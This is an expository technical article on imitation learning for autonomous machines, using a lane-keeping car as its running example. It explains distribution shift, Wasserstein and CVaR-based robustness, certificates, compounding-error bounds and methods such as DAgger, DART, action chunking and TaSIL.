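# Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning for Certifiable Autonomy

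## Imitation learning, distribution shift and what a certificate states

Imitation learning builds a controller from recordings of an expert doing the task. Engineers use it where good behavior is easier to show than to write down as rules, and they have applied it to road vehicles, drones, legged robots and robot arms. Its main weakness is that the recordings cover only the situations the expert met. Distributionally robust imitation learning methods protect the controller against a set of possible deployment conditions, each described as a probability distribution over situations. Some designs add a second, low-level controller and obtain a bound, proved in advance, on how far the machine can stray from what the expert would have done. Control researchers call such a bound a certificate.

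The running example here is a car that learns to keep its lane from recordings of human driving.

### A car that copies its driver

The car's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to what it does, such as a camera image to a steering command. A demonstration is a recording of human driving that pairs each image with the steering angle the human applied at that moment. Behavior cloning uses supervised learning on these pairs to train the network to match the human's steering.

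In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to steer a car, using about 72 hours of human driving, most of it in New Jersey. The training minimized the mean squared error between the network's steering and the driver's. Human recordings alone were "not sufficient", because a network that has never seen a recovery lets the car drift off the road. The team therefore added images from cameras mounted to the left and right of center, as well as artificially shifted and rotated views, and labeled each with the steering that would bring the car back in two seconds. They also discarded all footage of lane changes and turns and gave curves extra weight, so the situations in the training set were partly the engineers' choice.

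The team tested the network in a simulator that replayed recorded video, warping each frame to show the road from where the network's steering would have put the car. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions changed what it saw next. Comparing steering angles on fixed recordings cannot reveal drift, because the recorded car stays in its lane whatever the network outputs. The simulator logged a human intervention each time the car strayed more than 1 m from the lane center. On a typical real drive, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads.

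A small steering error matters mainly for where it takes the car. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, accordingly measure success by the imitation gap, the largest distance over time between the state under the learned policy and the state under the expert:

$$\max_k \lVert x_k(\xi,\hat\pi) - x_k(\xi,\pi^*)\rVert$$

Here $\xi$ is the starting state, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$. The car's state might consist of its lateral offset, heading and speed.

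### Where the shift comes from

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of situations in the demonstrations and the distribution in deployment. In imitation learning, the most familiar source is policy error, which causes policy-induced shift. For example, a network trained on human driving steers slightly differently from the human, so the car reaches positions the human never occupied, for which the network has no examples.

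The remaining sources have nothing to do with the quality of the copy. To describe them, control engineers distinguish the nominal system, the known model they design with, from the true system, the real machine with its unknown terms. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, write the two as

$$\text{nominal:}\quad dx_t = [f(t,x_t) + g(t)\,u_t]\,dt$$

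$$\text{true:}\quad dX_t = [f(t,X_t) + g(t)\,u_t + \Lambda_\mu(t,X_t)]\,dt + \Lambda_\sigma(t,X_t)\,dW_t$$

where $u_t$ is the control input and the functions $f$ and $g$ are known. The unknown function $\Lambda_\mu$ collects whatever the model gets wrong on average, such as worn tires, a heavy load or a sloping road surface. The term $dW_t$ is continuous random jitter, for instance from gusts and bumps, and $\Lambda_\sigma$, also unknown, sets its strength. Uncertainty from missing knowledge of the system is epistemic, and more data could reduce it. Uncertainty from randomness in the system is aleatoric, and more data can only describe it better. The last term of the true system mixes the two, because the car meets random gusts whose typical strength the engineers do not know either.

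Model error and random disturbance are therefore two further sources of shift, and starting conditions are a third. For example, the human may have begun every recording centered in the lane, while the deployed policy takes control on a bend, half a meter left of center. Gahlawat and colleagues group all three as uncertainty-induced shift and point out that it arises "even if one assumes perfect imitation" of the expert.

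Other road users are a fifth source. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) models them separately, as an uncertain environment with its own random state, because the equations for the car's motion don't describe what a cyclist will do.

Suppose the network reproduces the human's steering exactly for every image a camera could produce, so the policy error is zero. A loaded car still follows a different path from an unloaded one at the same steering angle, and a gust still pushes it sideways. A bad starting position still has to be corrected, and a truck may drift over the line in a way no recording contains. The car still ends up in unfamiliar situations, and better copying cannot prevent this. Gahlawat and colleagues therefore use a total imitation gap, which compares the true system under the learned policy with the nominal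 system under the expert and allows the two to start from different distributions.

### Measuring a shift

A method that guards against distribution shift must specify which shifts it covers, usually with an ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions it guards against. Designers commonly define this set as a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of a central distribution, often that of the data. Setting the radius for a road vehicle is hard, and a later section discusses it. The way distance between distributions is measured matters at least as much as the radius.

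The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of the field, picture the two distributions as piles of sand and look for the cheapest plan for reshaping one into the other. The order-$p$ version is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\, d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big)^{1/p}$$

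where $\gamma$ ranges over all transport plans between $P$ and $Q$, and $d$ is the distance a grain travels. Order 1 averages the distances. Order 2 averages their squares and takes the root, so long moves count for more.

Two common alternatives, total variation and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, ignore how far mass moves. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The KL divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. It is infinite when the first distribution puts mass where the second has none.

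Suppose the car's lateral offset is always 0 m in the demonstrations, but in deployment it is 0 m in 90% of cases and 1 m in the other 10%. The optimal transport plan moves 10% of the mass by 1 m, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ m and the order-2 distance is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1^2} \approx 0.32$ m. Total variation is 0.1, the difference in the probability of being off center. The KL divergence of deployment from demonstrations is infinite. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows vary it.

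| Offset in deployment | Order-1 Wasserstein | Order-2 Wasserstein | Total variation | KL from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases at 1 m | 0.10 m | 0.32 m | 0.1 | infinite |
| 10% of cases at 0.1 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.1 | infinite |
| 10% of cases at 3 m | 0.30 m | 0.95 m | 0.1 | infinite |
| All cases at 0.1 m | 0.10 m | 0.10 m | 1 | infinite |

A KL ball around these demonstrations, however large its radius, excludes every deployment in which the car leaves the center line. It covers only changes in how often already-seen situations occur, but the policy's problem is that it reaches new ones. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, note the same difficulty in training, where a learner often visits states the expert never did and the KL divergence stops giving useful guidance. Total variation stays finite, but it assigns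 a harmless uniform 10 cm offset the maximum distance, the same as an offset that puts the car in the next lane.

A Wasserstein ball allows larger shifts if they affect fewer cases. At order 1, a radius of 0.1 m allows 10% of cases to shift by 1 m, or 1% to shift by 10 m. At order 2, a radius of 0.32 m still allows 10% to shift by 1 m, but only 0.1% to shift by 10 m.

The result depends on how distance between states is defined. If the state includes both heading and offset, the distance needs a weight that converts radians to meters. Treating 0.1 radians as equal to 0.1 meters would be a mistake, because at 30 m/s a heading error of 0.1 radians carries the car sideways at 3 m/s.

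What a safety engineer wants to limit is usually the bad end of the distribution, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures that. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the deployment with 10% of cases at 1 m, the mean offset is 0.1 m, the CVaR for the worst fifth is 0.5 m, and for the worst tenth it is 1 m. For a loss $Y$ and a worst fraction $\varepsilon$, Sun, Cescon and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets*, use the standard formula

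$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Y) = \inf_\tau \{\tau + \varepsilon^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-\tau)_+]\}$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If positive values of $Y$ are violations of a limit, then $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(Y)\le 0$ implies that the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. The converse fails, because CVaR also counts how bad the violations are. Moving the stray 10% from 1 m to 3 m leaves the probability of being off center unchanged and triples the CVaR for the worst tenth.

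The radius and CVaR can be used together to calculate a safety margin. Sun and colleagues define their set by how far the mean and covariance may move from nominal values. When the central distribution is a single point at zero offset, their formula for the worst CVaR over the set reduces to $\rho/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\rho$ is the radius and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of worst cases considered. A radius of 0.32 m and a worst fraction of 10% give about 1 m, so the deployment in the example is as bad as any distribution in the set. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. To keep the worst-case CVaR within 0.85 m, the radius can be at most about 0.27 m for the worst tenth of cases and 0.085 m for the worst hundredth.

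### Three aims of robustness

"Robust" covers different ambitions. Kuhn and colleagues set them out as three optimization problems over a decision $x$ with loss $\ell$ and uncertain quantity $Z$:

- Good average performance: minimize $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ for one distribution $P$.
- Safety for every bounded disturbance: minimize the largest $\ell(x,z)$ over all $z$ in a fixed set.
- Safety for every distribution in a set: minimize the largest $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ over all $P$ in an ambiguity set.

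Behavior cloning optimizes average performance, using the demonstrations as a proxy for $P$. NVIDIA's 98% is an average over drives on particular roads and does not guarantee similar performance on others. A decision tuned to one distribution can do badly under a slightly different one.

A guarantee against every bounded disturbance requires no probabilities. If no gust exceeds the assumed force, the guarantee holds for any sequence of gusts, even one chosen by an adversary. But a planner that must allow for the strongest gust at every instant is cautious, and may find no acceptable path through a narrow lane, even though such a run of gusts almost never happens. Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, add that assuming a hard bound rules out standard noise models such as Brownian motion, which is unbounded.

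The distributional aim still uses probabilities but allows for errors in them. Sun and colleagues give a recent example for linear systems. Their controller satisfies each CVaR limit for every disturbance distribution in the set, including distributions with no upper bound on the disturbance, and the extra safety margin grows in proportion to the set's radius. They tested it on a simulated drone flying into the corner between a wall and the floor while a steady wind pushed it toward both. The baseline designed only for the nominal statistics exceeded the risk limit in some test cases, while the robust controller stayed below the limit in all of them.

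That guarantee depends on a radius that someone has to supply, and its proof requires disturbances to be independent from one step to the next. It covers a steady crosswind, which only shifts the mean, but not a gust that builds and fades over several seconds. The baseline method does cover such correlated disturbances, so the robust version loses that protection in exchange for a different kind.

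### What a certificate states

A certificate is a bound on behavior proved before deployment from stated assumptions. A test reports what happened in the cases tried, whereas a certificate covers every case that meets its assumptions. Gahlawat and colleagues look for a policy and a number $\rho$, known in advance, such that

$$\max_{t\in[0,T]} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t - x^*_t\rVert \le \rho$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the true system under the learned policy together with the low-level controller, and $x^*_t$ is the state of the nominal system under the expert. For the car, the expected distance from where the human would have put it stays below $\rho$ at every moment up to time $T$.

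The bound is relative to the human demonstrator, so if the demonstrator hugged the curb, a car with a tiny imitation gap does so too. It also limits only the expected distance. As in the lateral-offset example, an expected distance of 0.1 m is compatible with being 1 m off in 10% of cases. Tighter guarantees need bounds on higher moments or on the tail. Finally, the bound applies to each point in time separately. If a car strays 1 m for one randomly timed second in every ten-second run, the expected distance at any given time is 0.1 m, yet every run contains a 1 m departure. The limits of Sun and colleagues likewise apply to one constraint at one time step. With ten steps a second, knowing that each step has a 1% chance of violation is little help in estimating the chance of getting through a minute without one.

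The certificate depends on several assumptions. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that known constants bound how fast $\Lambda_\mu$ and $\Lambda_\sigma$ grow with the state, so engineers must know how large the model's error can be but need not know its form. The policies must be smooth, and certain moments of the state must stay bounded. The nominal car under the human's policy must also be contracting, which means that trajectories from different starting points approach each other exponentially fast.

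Hakobyan and colleagues assume that obstacles "do not react to the system". That may be reasonable for a drone among drifting objects, but on a highway a merging driver speeds up or yields in response to the car. Their safety guarantee also holds only at the planner's sampling instants, unless the designer enlarges the radius to cover the time between them.

If an assumption fails, the mathematics is still correct, but the guarantee no longer applies to the real car. The assumptions therefore have to hold across the whole operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the vehicle is intended for). For example, an error constant estimated on dry asphalt cannot support a certificate for a car that will also drive on ice.

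## How a copied policy's errors compound

Policy-induced shift tends to worsen during a run because each error takes the cloned policy to a state less like those in the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this compounding error. Its growth rate depends as much on the machine and the demonstrations as on how accurately the policy copies the expert.

### The quadratic bound

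*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gave the classical estimate of how a copied policy's errors compound. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is out of its lane. Suppose also that, on the states the expert visits, the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's in a fraction $e$ of steps.

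Now compare two runs with the same start and the same chance events, one under the expert and one under the learned policy. They coincide until the first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps, which is $Te$. After that the error rate $e$ is no help, because it describes only the expert's states. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most $T$. With $J$ for the expected total cost,

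$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le Te \times T = eT^2$$

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If the network disagrees with the driver once in 10,000 decisions, the chance of a disagreement within the minute is at most 6%, and the bound on the expected time out of lane is $0.06 \times 600 = 36$ steps, or 3.6 seconds. For a two-minute drive, the bound is four times as large, at 14.4 seconds. A more precise bound, which accounts for later mistakes leaving less time out of lane, is about half as large but still grows with the square of the drive's length.

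Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to tasks in which a cloned policy does incur an extra cost of this order, so the square is not an artifact of a loose proof. In these tasks, one mistake is enough to spoil the rest of the run.

### DAgger and DART

A policy that can recover from a mistake avoids most of this cost, but it has to learn recovery from somewhere. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which works in rounds:

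1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learned policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

The gain depends on $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that if a policy has error rate $e$ on the states *it* reaches, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uTe$. If the human needs at most one second, or ten steps, to bring the car back, the bound for the one-minute drive falls from 36 steps to $10 \times 600 \times 0.0001 = 0.6$. If nobody could recover from the mistake, $u$ is as large as $T$, and the bound is again proportional to $T^2$. DAgger finds a suitable policy after a number of rounds that grows roughly in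 proportion to $uT$, provided that some policy in the chosen class can fit all the collected states well. These states are harder to fit than the demonstrations alone because the early policies reach unusual states.

They tested DAgger on a racing video game in which a human steered a kart around a track floating in space. A linear controller learned to adjust the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. With plain cloning, more laps of human driving did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

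DAgger requires an expert who is available throughout training and a machine that can safely visit the states a half-trained policy leads it to. A kart can fall off the track without hurting anyone, but on a real road, a human would have to supply steering angles for a car that is not responding to them, possibly while it veers off the road.

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) needs less. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, add random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration, so that the expert has to correct the resulting deviations and the recordings contain recoveries. NVIDIA's side cameras served the same purpose, with geometry supplying the corrective labels. The noise should resemble the errors the trained policy will make, which nobody knows in advance. DART therefore trains a preliminary policy, measures its errors on held-out demonstrations,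 and sets the noise covariance to

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(x_t)-\pi^*(x_t)\big)^\top$$

scaled up or down by a guess at the final policy's total error. DART needs an expert who can cope with the disturbances and a way to inject them, but the half-trained policy never controls the machine.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART matched DAgger's final performance, and on the hardest, a humanoid, it took a third of DAgger's computing time. The noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during data collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less than the expert. Four people also taught a real Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. With 40 demonstrations each, cloning succeeded in 49% of trials and DART in 79%. Doubling the noise scale lowered DART's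 success rate to 72%, possibly because the people found the stronger noise hard to work against.

The theory behind DART is weaker than these results. Laskey and colleagues bound the shift by the KL divergence between runs of the learned policy and the demonstrations, and prove that noise reduces this divergence. But without noise the divergence is infinite whenever the policy errs, for the reason given in the lane-offset example, so the proof shows only that noise makes it finite, not how large it still is.

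### When errors fade and when they grow

The quadratic bound treats each action as either right or wrong, but steering errors vary in size, and whether they grow or shrink from one step to the next matters more than how often they occur.

Suppose the car's lateral offset $x$ changes by exactly the correction $u$ that the policy applies, so $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. The human corrects a tenth of the offset at each step, $u = -0.1x$. Every recording begins in the center of the lane, so the data contain only $x = 0$ and $u = 0$. A learned policy has a small bias of 0.02 m and some slope $k$ of its own, $u = kx + 0.02$. Its distance from the human's path then follows

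$$\text{error}(t+1) = a\,\text{error}(t) + 0.02, \qquad a = 1 + k$$

On the demonstrations every such policy is wrong by exactly 0.02 m, whatever its slope. In deployment the slope decides everything:

| Slope $k$ | Factor $a$ | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (same as the human) | 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
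| +0.1 | 1.1 | 0.32 m | 23 m | 2,756 m |

With $a = 0.9$, the error levels off at $0.02/(1-0.9) = 0.2$ m. With $a = 1$, it grows steadily, and its sum over the run grows with the square of $T$, much as in the classical bound. With $a = 1.1$, it grows exponentially. The last entry is unrealistic for a car, which would have used up its 0.85 m of spare lane by step 18. Halving the bias would delay that only to step 24, whereas with $a = 0.9$ it would lower the limit to 0.1 m.

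The first row is a case of contraction. Two cars that start 1 m apart under the same policy are 0.35 m apart after ten steps, and the gap keeps shrinking by a tenth per step. Contraction in this basic sense compares different starting points. Incremental input-to-state stability also covers different inputs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use an exponential version, which requires constants $C \ge 1$ and $a < 1$ such that any two runs satisfy

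$$\lVert x_t - x'_t\rVert \le C a^{t-1}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} a^{t-1-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert$$

The first term is the effect of the starting point, which fades over time. The second adds up past differences in input, with older ones counting less. Once the first term has faded, a constant input difference $d$ can therefore push the runs at most $Cd/(1-a)$ apart. With $C = 1$, $d = 0.02$ and $a = 0.9$, this gives the 0.2 m in the table.

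A machine has this property open-loop if it holds for the machine alone under any fixed sequence of commands, and closed-loop if it holds for the machine together with a policy. The car in the example lacks it open-loop, since an offset persists if nobody steers, but has it closed-loop with the human driver, who corrects the offset. A copy that matches the human on every recorded state can still have the wrong slope and lose the property. The certificate of Gahlawat and colleagues assumes that the car is contracting under its human driver, which doesn't guarantee that it is contracting under the learned policy. One remedy, covered in the next section, is to match the expert's derivatives during training.

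### When cloning does not depend on the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the gap between behavior cloning and interactive methods such as DAgger came from the loss function and the analysis. The quadratic bound had seemed to show that interactive methods were better. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is also used to train language models and penalizes a policy by the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the expert's action.

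They assume that the set of candidate policies $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and that the total reward in a run lies between 0 and $R$. For a deterministic expert and $n$ demonstrations, the shortfall in reward is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The older analysis bounds the error per step and multiplies by the number of steps, $T$, to cover the whole run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the learned policy departs from the expert anywhere in a run, so $T$ does not appear in their bound. Each full demonstration is evidence about that probability. If a candidate policy disagreed with the expert somewhere in 5% of runs, there would be about a 0.6% chance that none of 100 demonstrations would reveal it. The probability of a disagreement is the same whether one checks the expert's states or the learned policy's,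 because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement.

If the reward at each step can be up to 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. No method, including DAgger, can do better across all policy classes. Foster and colleagues prove this with a small example in which the expert can easily recover from any mistake.

The guarantee weakens in three cases. If the policy uses separate parameters for each time step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic dependence on $T$ returns, though DAgger can then help. If the expert's policy lies outside $\Pi$, the guarantee depends on the horizon again under the usual measure of misfit. A randomized expert slows learning from a rate of $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt n$.

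Foster and colleagues tested imitators on tasks of increasing length. With a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the shortfall in normalized reward did not rise as the task got longer. It did rise when the task was to close a sequence of brackets correctly, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert. Each imitator had the same network architecture as its expert, which ensured that the experiments satisfied the first assumption, but this can't be arranged when the expert is a human driver.

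### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, and a network almost never reproduces one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a smooth function on an interval. From $n$ exact samples, a learner can estimate the function everywhere to within about $1/n$, yet the estimate still differs from the true value at practically every new point. If each estimate is counted as either right or wrong, the error rate is 100%, which makes Ross and Bagnell's bound vacuous. The theorem of Foster and colleagues still holds, but it relies on a quantity being small, which is impossible for a deterministic expert with continuous actions.

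Simchowitz and colleagues then ask how badly errors can compound under conditions that look favorable. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the machine is incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The learner does not know the dynamics and sees only demonstrations. Its policy must be smooth and depend only on the current state, and if the policy is random, its noise must have the same distribution in every state.

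For some tasks, the policy's error on the expert's states provably shrinks with more data to some small $\epsilon_n$, while its extra cost when deployed for $T$ steps is at least a constant times $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result holds for every algorithm that produces such a policy from demonstrations, including forms of reinforcement learning that use recorded data.

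A copied policy's errors can compound even when a stable expert controls a stable machine. The proof uses a machine with two coordinates that comes in two versions, each stable when left alone and each with its own expert. Most of the time, the demonstrations move along only the second coordinate, where both versions and both experts look the same. Copying the expert there cancels a coupling between the coordinates that kept the first version stable. For one choice of the construction's parameter, an error in the first coordinate then multiplies at each step by $1.5 + k$ in the first version and by $-0.875 + k$ in the second, where $k$ is the learned policy's feedback. The first expert uses $k = -1.5$ and the second uses $k = 0.875$, so each removes the error in one step. Because the learner cannot tell which version it faces, its best compromise is $k = -0.3125$, which makes errors grow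 by about 19% per step in both. A second part of the construction, with a nonlinear function that is hard to learn exactly, supplies the initial error.

If the machine is unstable without its expert, the factor worsens to $2^T$ and applies to every policy, including those that use memory or elaborate randomness, as long as the state has enough dimensions for the length of the task.

These worst-case theorems are consistent with the walker's good results, because they show that hard systems exist without showing that a given robot is one of them. A walker can also keep earning full reward while its position drifts away from the expert's, which the imitation gap would count as error. In the recursion, Foster and colleagues treat tasks where the 0.02 is usually exactly zero, so the factor $a$ has no effect. Simchowitz and colleagues treat tasks where the corresponding term is never zero and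 $a$ can't be determined from the data.

The simulations used the hard construction. As training went on, error on held-out demonstrations fell while error in deployment rose. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the machine settles by itself if nothing destabilizes it.

The proofs also suggest two ways to avoid the problem. A learner that knows the dynamics could restrict itself to policies that stabilize the machine. Certified designs in this field start from a known nominal system, an advantage that the learner in the theorem lacks. Alternatively, Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread smoothly over all directions, even for machines that are unstable on their own.

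### Action chunking and exploratory data

Many robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out several of them before taking a new observation. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the usual justification is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to compound its errors. Zhang and colleagues give a different reason. The policy gets no feedback during a chunk, so even one with the wrong slope cannot amplify an error, and if the machine is stable open-loop, the error shrinks. If the machine alone multiplies an error by $a = 0.9$ at each step, the error shrinks tenfold in 22 steps.

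Their theorem requires open-loop incremental stability, policies that do not change too abruptly with the state, and a learned policy that would stabilize some simulated model of the machine, even an inaccurate one. The total squared deviation from the expert's run is then at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, for tasks of any length, provided the executed chunk is longer than a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the stability constants. The first lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does not cover chunked policies, because these act partly on old observations.

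On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that executing somewhat longer action chunks greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action did not bring the same benefit. The robot arm has a low-level controller that tracks commanded positions, which makes it stable open-loop. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. A road car is more like the running robot. At 30 m/s, a heading error of 0.02 radians carries the car 0.3 m sideways during a half-second chunk, without correction during the chunk.

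For machines that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are collected. As in DART, they add noise to the expert's commands but record the commands the expert intended. Unlike in DART, the noise has a fixed size and the same strength in every direction, and half of the demonstrations have no added noise. Because policy errors enter the machine through the same controls as the noise, the noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the recordings show how the expert responds there. In the lane example, a recording with the car 0.2 m off center shows the human correcting by −0.02 m, which rules out the policy with slope +0.1.

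If the expert stabilizes the machine and both the policies and the dynamics are smooth, the total squared deviation is at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the training error, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The noise-free half of the training data is important because noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear machine, so training only on noisy runs can leave an error that more data will not remove.

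In simulation, this one-off collection performed about as well as DAgger and DART. Laskey and colleagues, however, had found that untuned noise did poorly and led to unsafe policies. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Their noise had a standard deviation of 1 on every control and was present in nearly all demonstrations, whereas the larger disturbances in the 2025 tests were around 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neither comparison involved a human expert working against untuned noise.

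*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (late 2026) supports the emphasis on recovery. It studies the control of a plasma, a physical system with unstable directions, and proves that errors can grow exponentially under cloning but only polynomially when training limits the error on the learner's own states, as DAgger aims to do. The guarantee assumes that the learned control field varies smoothly in space.

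*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests the premise of the chunking theorem. The study introduced action errors at individual states and measured whether they grew, both within a chunk and when the policy replanned. Few states were clearly stable, and amplification was common among the states where the growth rate could be determined. Errors grow at first and then saturate, so the measured rate depends on how long the errors are tracked, and a single constant such as $a$ is a simplification. The paper recommends training recovery explicitly, with deliberate perturbations, because standard imitation learning does not reliably produce it.

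## Training that matches the expert's derivatives

In the lane example, every candidate policy had the same 0.02 m error on the recordings, but whether the car stayed in its lane depended on the slope of the policy's response to an offset. Behavior cloning compares only actions. *TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed Taylor Series Imitation Learning, whose loss penalizes differences between the learned policy and the expert's in both actions and derivatives at the recorded states. A policy's first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, which for the car contains the change in steering per meter of offset and per radian of heading error.

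### Policy error as a disturbance

In any state $x$, the learned policy's command equals the expert's command plus some difference $\Delta$:

$$\hat\pi(x) = \pi^*(x) + \Delta(x)$$

A car under the learned policy therefore moves exactly like a car under the human driver while somebody nudges the steering by $\Delta$. How far such nudges can push the car depends on how well the human's driving absorbs them. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that it absorbs them in the sense of incremental input-to-state stability, in a more general form than the exponential one given earlier. There must be an increasing gain function $\gamma$, with $\gamma(0)=0$, such that nudges no larger than $s$ never move the car more than $\gamma(s)$ from its undisturbed path. The imitation gap then satisfies

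$$\max_k \lVert x_k(\xi,\hat\pi) - x_k(\xi,\pi^*)\rVert \le \gamma\Big(\max_k \lVert \Delta(x_k(\xi,\hat\pi))\rVert\Big)$$

The driver who corrects a tenth of the offset at each step has the gain $\gamma(s) = 10s$, so errors of up to 0.02 m per step can cause a gap of at most 0.2 m.

This inequality does not help in training, because its right side depends on errors in the states the learned policy reaches, and the demonstrations contain only the states the expert reaches.

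### A tube around the expert's path

To get around this, Pfrommer and colleagues consider a tube that contains every state within a distance $g$ of the expert's path. Suppose that the two policies differ by at most $\gamma^{-1}(g)$ everywhere in the tube, where $\gamma^{-1}(g)$ is the largest nudge that the expert can hold to a deviation of $g$:

$$\max_t \sup_{\lVert v\rVert\le g}\lVert \pi^*(x^*_t+v)-\hat\pi(x^*_t+v)\rVert \le \gamma^{-1}(g)$$

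Then the car never leaves the tube. The proof goes step by step along the run. Both cars start in the same state. If the learned policy's car has stayed inside the tube so far, every nudge has been at most $\gamma^{-1}(g)$, so the next state is at most $g$ from the expert's path and also lies inside the tube.

The condition still concerns states off the path, but only nearby ones, and a smooth function's derivatives at a point determine its values close to that point. A Taylor expansion to order $p$ bounds the difference between the policies anywhere in the tube by

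$$\sum_{j=0}^{p}\frac{g^j}{j!}\,\lVert\partial_x^j\Delta(x^*_t)\rVert + \frac{2L}{(p+1)!}\,g^{p+1}$$

where $L$ limits the size of both policies' derivatives of order $p+1$. Every term in the sum depends only on recorded states, so training can make it small. The loss is the average over the orders of the largest error along each demonstration:

$$\ell_p = \frac{m_0+m_1+\dots+m_p}{p+1},\qquad m_j = \max_t\,\lVert \partial_x^j\Delta(x^*_t)\rVert$$

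With $p=0$, this is behavior cloning with the loss taken at the worst time step. In their experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues sum over time steps instead of taking the maximum, and weight each derivative order separately.

For the lane policies $u = kx + 0.02$, the first-order loss separates what cloning can't:

| Learned slope $k$ | Loss with $p=0$ | Loss with $p=1$ | Smallest tube that meets the condition |
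|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (same as the human) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 m |
| −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.40 m |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | none |
| +0.1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | none |

Any slope within 0.1 of the human's gives a finite tube, because the driver can absorb errors that grow by less than a tenth of the offset.

The general theorem is stricter. For a linear gain $\gamma(s)=cs$ and $p=1$, with $cL\ge 1$, it requires the Jacobian error on the path to be at most $1/(4c)$ and the action error at most $1/(16c^2L)$. The imitation gap is then at most $8c$ times the largest action error. With $c=10$ and $L=0.1$ per meter, the policy's slope must be within 0.025 of the human's and its action error below about 6 mm per step, which guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 m. The worst linear policy that meets these conditions would drift about 8 cm. The bound does not depend on the length of the run, whereas the classical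 bound for cloning grows with the square of that length.

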